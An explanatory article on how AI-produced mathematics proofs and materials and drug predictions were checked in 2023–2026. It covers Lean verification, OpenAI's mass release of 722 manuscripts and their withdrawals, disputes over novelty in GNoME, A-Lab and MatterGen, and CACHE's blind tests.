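OpenAI was more careful this time. The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) places the announcement in the week before 26 May. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided a newer model to a complete Lean proof. This was surprising because the disproof relies on class field theory, a deep part of number theory that in 2025 had seemed far too large to write in Lean.

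The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, fell by July. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using polynomials. An example is

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches areas near each point. Here the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes the original. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it. One such map that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture, because no map can undo it.

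Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension too, but doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. A computer algebra program can confirm almost instantly that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. Tao noted that July, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

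The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the version of the k-SAT puzzle in which every condition involves three variables. Trying every combination of true and false for n variables takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Under the hypothesis, cleverer methods can reduce the 2 to a smaller number above 1, but the time still grows exponentially. Refuting it requires an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. Nobody can confirm that slower growth by timing a program, because the claim is about what happens as n grows without limit.

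OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, whose main algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October.

| Result | What a checker has to do | Who checked it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | Follow an argument in advanced number theory | Nine outside mathematicians; Lean proof after about five weeks |
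| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Work out one determinant and compare two outputs | Anyone with a computer algebra program, almost at once |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | Read the formal statement and run Lean | Lean proof on the day of release; simpler proofs within days |

The time needed to check a claim depended much more on the form of the evidence than on the fame of the problem. The Jacobian conjecture had been open for 87 years, but its counterexample fits in a few lines. The unit distance disproof also uses a counterexample, but one that needs infinitely many arrangements of points, and a checker has to follow a proof that they all work. The quick simplification of the 3-SAT result gave specialists an argument they could read, which the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not at first provide.

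### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

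After the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI began working with an independent group of advisers, which it introduced in September in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and it drew on their advice for this release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it published the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the model is private and OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

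OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error invalidated the argument in one, and the other two had used the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread to other papers and that he expected people to find more. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release.

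Other results in the release also depend on one another. One manuscript extends Hilbert's tenth problem from whole numbers to fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. Human mathematicians also build on each other's new work, but they don't usually rely on several unrefereed papers from the same week.

### What came with the Lean code

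None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. About 45 per cent of the 722 did, or roughly 325 papers, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. Not all of these are certain to be correct. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary.

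That leaves about 250 theorems for which the code at least states the main result. When Buzzard wrote, more than five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically checked that these statements match the papers and that the proofs pass his other tests. He had no reason to expect failures.

The work needed to check these claims varies a lot. In one of the October papers, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since superseded this partial result. The formal statement of the 7/8 result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so an expert can check the statement in minutes.

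Axiom, an AI mathematics company, announced that it had formally verified the classification of finite simple groups. To understand what its system proved, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are correct is that the proof works. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. This reasoning is good but incomplete, because a definition that is too broad would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

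Running the code can also be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Axios reports that some of Axiom's proofs have passed peer review at journals. Axiom's system writes the proofs in Lean, and human mathematicians add an explanation. Journals could not easily review all 722 papers in OpenAI's release. With two referees per paper, they would need 1,444 reports, mostly from volunteers.

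The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that people on social media mocked that sentence, and he compares it to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who wanted his identities. Aaronson is right that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. The association would have had a better case if it had complained that OpenAI left the work of checking to people it doesn't pay. The company has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI.

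### What was the success rate?

OpenAI did not always say how often its models failed. Around the start of August 2026 it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result and an estimated total cost of $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out on his blog that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. A month later theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2 per cent.

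There is an official number of attempts for October, but the success rate still depends on whether solving a special case counts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | about 4,000 attempted | 9.3% |
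| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | about 4,000 attempted | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | about 4,000 attempted | 5.9% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 372 with a published result | 63% |

The 5.9 per cent figure is the fairest measure of how often the model solved a problem it was given. The 63 per cent figure leaves out all the problems on which the model made no progress. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by the 4,000 problems would give 18 per cent, but would count some problems more than once.

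A stricter reader might accept only results with a complete Lean proof, which Leech and colleagues put at 42 per cent. If that is a share of the 372 problems, it comes to about 156 problems, or 3.9 per cent of the attempts.

All of these rates also depend on which problems OpenAI chose. The company had earlier reported a success rate of 45 per cent, so the 4,000 may have included many harder problems. But Leech and colleagues counted 90 problems that the model had apparently solved among the 500 that AI models ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, that is a success rate of 18 per cent, about twice the overall rate. Either importance is a poor guide to difficulty for these models, or the rest of the list was unusually hard.

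OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as much on average, the total computing per result was equivalent to about 32 hours (3 × 4,000 / 372).

The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether a result that Lean has properly checked is true, but it matters a good deal for the papers without Lean code. Suppose that the model proves 370 results correctly, and that in 1 per cent of its other 3,630 attempts it writes a wrong proof that looks right. About 36 of the apparent successes, or 9 per cent, would then be false. If it had tried only 400 problems and proved the same 370, the same error rate would probably not have produced any false results.

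The three withdrawn manuscripts are less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 without Lean code. Buzzard still counted only three on 12 November, but the low count is reassuring only if people had read the others closely.

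## How have AI claims in laboratory science been tested?

Most of the testing came after the announcements, when outside chemists re-examined the published data. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals, and a team at a robotic laboratory in California reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Critics found that many of the crystals were slight variations on known ones, and the laboratory's team later gave up its claim that the compounds were new. Drug research has a better arrangement in CACHE, a contest in which an independent laboratory measures molecules chosen by computational teams.

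A proof checker can settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms, but no program can confirm that a predicted crystal exists, because even calculations without mistakes rest on an approximate theory of how atoms behave. Someone has to make the substance and then identify it, which is often the harder step. A failed attempt doesn't refute the prediction, because a different recipe might work.

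### What counts as stable, new or discovered

Chemists call a compound stable if it can't lower its energy by turning into other substances made of the same atoms. Suppose elements A and B have only two known compounds, AB, with an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements, and A₂B, with −0.60 eV. AB could turn into A₂B and leftover B, but that mixture averages −0.45 eV, so AB is stable. Then somebody finds AB₂, at −0.48 eV. AB's energy is still −0.50 eV, but an equal mixture of A₂B and AB₂ averages −0.54 eV, so AB is no longer stable.

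Novelty is harder to define. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of table salt and potassium chloride, which can mix in any proportion within one crystal. A chemist could make endless "new" compounds by changing the proportion slightly each time. Chemists call such a crystal disordered because the sodium and potassium atoms sit at random in the same set of positions, whereas in an ordered crystal each element has its own positions. An ordered version of a known disordered compound would arguably be new, but only if someone shows that the atoms are ordered.

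"Discovered" can mean that a computer has predicted a compound, that someone has made it, or that it has proved useful. The 2023 announcements used the word in the first two senses.

### DeepMind's 2.2 million crystals

DeepMind's program GNoME proposes crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network estimates the energy of each. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checks the promising candidates, and the results are used to train the network further. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported that this made the search about ten times more efficient.

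The program found 2.2 million structures that were stable against every competing structure known at the time. Many of the new structures also compete with one another, as AB and AB₂ do, and only about 380,000 remain stable when they are all included in the comparison. The company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), based its headline on the larger number.

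In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists with decades of experience in finding new compounds, examined part of the list of predicted compounds. They proposed that a worthwhile prediction should be credible, novel and of some evident use, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

Some entries on the stable list were chemically odd. One contained 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, with much of the fluorine present as separate gas molecules. More than 18,000 contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium ore, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these radioactive compounds made up about 11 per cent of the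 list, and their radioactivity rules out most uses.

Disorder was a more serious problem. GNoME's calculations put every atom in a definite position and apply at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, similar elements tend to mix at random, so a calculation may predict an ordered crystal when a chemist would get a known disordered one. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten of the 384,870 stable entries at random and traced all ten to structures already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue. Ten is a small sample, but ten out of ten would be unlikely if fewer than three quarters of the list had similar counterparts.

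The two chemists were impressed by one of the ten because it had a new combination of elements in a known structure. They also thought the program's overall compositions were credible. They objected to the claim of an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity" because the list contained proposed compounds that nobody had shown to be useful. DeepMind told the news site 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by its claims and that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials independently. That is good evidence that some predictions are right, but it doesn't address the complaint about the rest.

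### Forty-one compounds in 17 days

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was meant to close the gap between predicting compounds and making them. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes one model, trained on published syntheses, that suggested up to five recipes for each target, and another that suggested a temperature. The lab counted a synthesis as successful if the target made up more than half of the product.

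If the first recipes failed, the software used what it had learned about which powders react with each other to choose new ones. For one target, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, early attempts stopped at intermediate compounds that would release little energy by reacting further. The software found a route through a different intermediate that would release nearly ten times as much, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

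The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets". Soon afterwards, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, posted on X that the paper had very serious problems. According to Chemistry World, Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted him and suggested they do a fuller analysis together.

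They and their colleagues, writing as Leeman and colleagues, examined 36 products that they took the paper to class as full successes. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The predicted crystal is an ordered version of a known disordered one, with no evidence of order | 24 |
| The model fits the X-ray data too badly to show what the sample contains | 18 |
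| The structure fitted to the data is not the one predicted | 8 |
| The compound was already in the database | 3 |

Only the calcium iron phosphate had none of these problems. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the lab had made no new materials, because it had misidentified most of the products and the few it had identified correctly were already known.

Five of the products contained lead and antimony and were probably disordered compounds that chemists had reported in the 1980s. These compounds are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

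### The missing peak

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how someone can mistake a known substance for a new one. Its atoms are arranged like those in table salt, with magnesium and nickel in place of sodium and oxygen in place of chlorine. The predicted version is ordered, with nickel at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. But a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years, can have the same composition.

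X-rays can tell the two apart. When they hit a powdered crystal, they produce a peak at each angle where waves from successive layers of atoms arrive in step. The condition is

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers, and 2θ the angle between the incoming and outgoing rays. With X-rays from a standard copper source (1.54 Å) and layers 4.20 Å apart, sin θ is 0.183 and 2θ is 21.1 degrees.

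But there is another layer of atoms halfway between each pair of layers, and at this angle its waves arrive exactly out of step with theirs. If the metals are disordered, all the layers are the same on average, so the waves cancel and no peak appears. In the ordered crystal, layers with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. Electrons scatter the X-rays, and a nickel atom has 28 electrons while a magnesium atom has 12, so the layers containing nickel scatter more strongly. The waves therefore don't cancel completely, and there should be a peak at 21.1 degrees.

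The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. The spacing of its atoms also fits the known mixture. The repeating cube is 4.214 Å wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide, and it shrinks more or less steadily as nickel replaces magnesium. The sample's cube was 4.203 Å wide, so about (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172), or 26 per cent, of its metal atoms were nickel, which is very close to the one in four in the formula. The lab had therefore made a known kind of mixture with the right composition.

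When the team noticed that an ordered structure fitted the data badly, it fitted a disordered version instead. That is sensible for working out what a sample contains. But the prediction was of an ordered crystal, and replacing it with a disordered one after seeing the data removes the feature that would have made the compound new.

X-rays can't always show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons, so the ordered and disordered versions of one of the lead compounds should give almost identical patterns. A chemist would need another kind of measurement to claim that a sample is the ordered version.

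Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and acknowledged that their fits were not definitive. These limitations matter for samples that may contain several substances, but matter little for Mg₃NiO₄, where the argument depends on the visible absence of a peak.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab project, first replied with new evidence that the products contained the right elements, but this was never in much doubt because the robots had weighed them out. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples", according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

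Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction* in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They checked the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. These changes lowered the success rate from 41 of 58 (71 per cent) to 36 of 57 (63 per cent). They also removed the word "novel" from the paper's title, but the figure of 41 novel compounds still appears in a summary line under the corrected abstract.

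The corrected paper also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Under that definition, both sides can be right about many of the same samples. The A-Lab often made its target composition, a real achievement for a machine working unattended, and Leeman and colleagues were right that this didn't amount to discovering new materials. Reviewers checked the new analysis, so the 63 per cent figure is more reliable than the original, but it measures only success at synthesis. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that Ceder remains very optimistic about the approach: "I don't think people know what's about to hit them."

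### A compound credited to MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals with requested properties, such as being hard to compress. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) describe having one of its designs, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, made in a laboratory as a demonstration. They acknowledged that the sample was disordered but still presented it as new.

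Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, fitted Microsoft's X-ray data with TaCrO₄, a disordered oxide first reported in 1971. TaCrO₄ has the same structure as the compound Microsoft predicted, but equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. The fit was better than Microsoft's, and it put tantalum at 43 per cent of the metal atoms, closer to the known compound's 50 per cent than to the predicted compound's 33 per cent. Microsoft's analysis had assumed that the atoms didn't vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimate of how much of each metal is present.

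The database Microsoft used to check for novelty contained the known oxide, and MatterGen's training data included three ordered versions of it. The check could miss the match because the proposed formula was different and the published structures showed the same crystal in different orientations.

Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, so whether it was "already known" depends on how one treats mixtures. Juelsholt would accept a new proportion as a discovery if it had better properties, but the 1971 compound is harder to compress than MatterGen's (181 gigapascals, against a measured 169). His case is strong against the one compound Microsoft had made, but not against MatterGen's proposals in general. He found no other known compounds among the published ones, apart from some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already flagged as probably disordered. He didn't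 contact the Microsoft team before publishing, and he thought the sample should be measured again.

### How many predicted materials has anyone made?

When DeepMind announced GNoME, other researchers had independently made 736 of its predicted crystals, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. A 2026 review, *From prediction to realization*, still contrasts millions of predicted structures with "only several hundred" made at the time of publication. The 736 crystals are about 0.2 per cent of the 380,000 that GNoME predicted to be stable, but this is not a success rate, since nobody has tried to make most of the others. Calculating one would also require the number of failed attempts, which chemists rarely publish.

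Recent projects still predict far more materials than they make. MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials* describes how researchers steered generative models towards crystals with unusual quantum properties, generated millions of candidates and synthesised two. Mingda Li, one of the researchers, said the field doesn't need ten million new materials: "We just need one really good material." The start-up Discovered Materials asked seven language models to find heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. According to its *Material Discovery Bench*, all seven found candidates that passed the company's calculations, but only one candidate across all the models had a plausible recipe for making it. The company is trying to make its candidates in its own laboratory.

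In December 2026, the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily reported in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗？* that an AI agent had screened 2.4 million crystals in July and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. The article also quoted the Nobel laureate Konstantin Novoselov, who said he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery in the past five or six years. Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University was more positive, saying that developing an alloy might now take six months to three years instead of 20 years. Both may be right, because improving an alloy for a known purpose is a different task from finding an unknown compound.

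### How CACHE tests predicted drugs

CACHE, short for Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, applies CASP's idea to drug discovery. The Canadian non-profit Conscience runs it with the Structural Genomics Consortium, a research partnership. The organisers name a protein, and each team uses software of its choice to pick molecules that should bind to it. The organisers then buy the molecules, many of them made to order, and a laboratory that did not choose them tests whether they bind. Teams whose molecules succeed can submit similar ones for another round, and the organisers publish the results.

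The first target was part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Nobody knew of a molecule that bound to that part, so teams couldn't look up an answer. Each of the 23 teams could choose up to 100 molecules. The organisers reported in 2024 that 73 of the 1,955 molecules they tested (3.7 per cent) had bound in the initial measurement. After the follow-up round, only seven families of molecules had passed two different kinds of test.

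Even those seven bound weakly. Chemists measure binding by the concentration of a molecule needed to occupy half of the protein, so a lower figure means stronger binding. The best hits needed concentrations of 18 to 140 micromolar, while a good drug often needs a thousandth of that. The organisers concluded that recent advances were not enough for difficult targets.

Novelty was again a problem in a later CACHE challenge, on a coronavirus protein. More than 85 per cent of the 1,739 molecules chosen were chemically new, but the best confirmed hits resembled previously published molecules.

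CACHE's hit rates are low but interpretable, because the organisers set the binding threshold and counted every molecule that failed. They also required a second kind of measurement, which matters because the initial test can be wrong. The software's contribution would be easier to judge if the laboratory also tested randomly selected molecules against the same protein.

### What would a blind test of materials cost?

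The A-Lab team had a list of targets and a yield threshold, and it reported its failures. But the same team chose the targets, made the samples and identified them, and it didn't define "new" in a way outsiders would recognise. GNoME's list had no laboratory test built into it, and Microsoft chose which of MatterGen's proposals to make.

In a blind assessment, an organiser would exclude predicted materials that contain radioactive elements or are too dangerous to handle, then draw targets at random from each program's remaining predictions. Independent laboratories would try to make them. Crystallographers would identify each product knowing which elements went into it but not which structure the program had predicted, so they would also have to consider known compounds. The rules would state in advance whether a disordered version counts as a success. Some targets should come from a simple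 method, such as swapping one element for a similar one, to show what the AI adds.

A sample of 100 targets would give the success rate to within about ten percentage points. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes for 57 targets in 17 days, so its robots could attempt 100 targets in about a month. Identifying the products properly would take much longer. If each one needed two weeks of a chemist's time, the work would take about four years and cost roughly $600,000, at $150,000 a year including equipment. That is close to the value of CASP's US government grant in 2024.

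CACHE's predictions are easier to test than predicted crystals, because its organisers can order molecules from a supplier. At around $100 each, the 1,955 molecules in its first round would have cost about $200,000. Nobody sells predicted crystals, and a laboratory that fails to make one can't be sure whether the prediction or the recipe was wrong. The A-Lab, for example, failed to make Mg₃NiO₄ until people reground the powder by hand and heated it to a higher temperature. A fair test would therefore have to fix the number of attempts in advance and report the share of targets that chemists could make in that many attempts.
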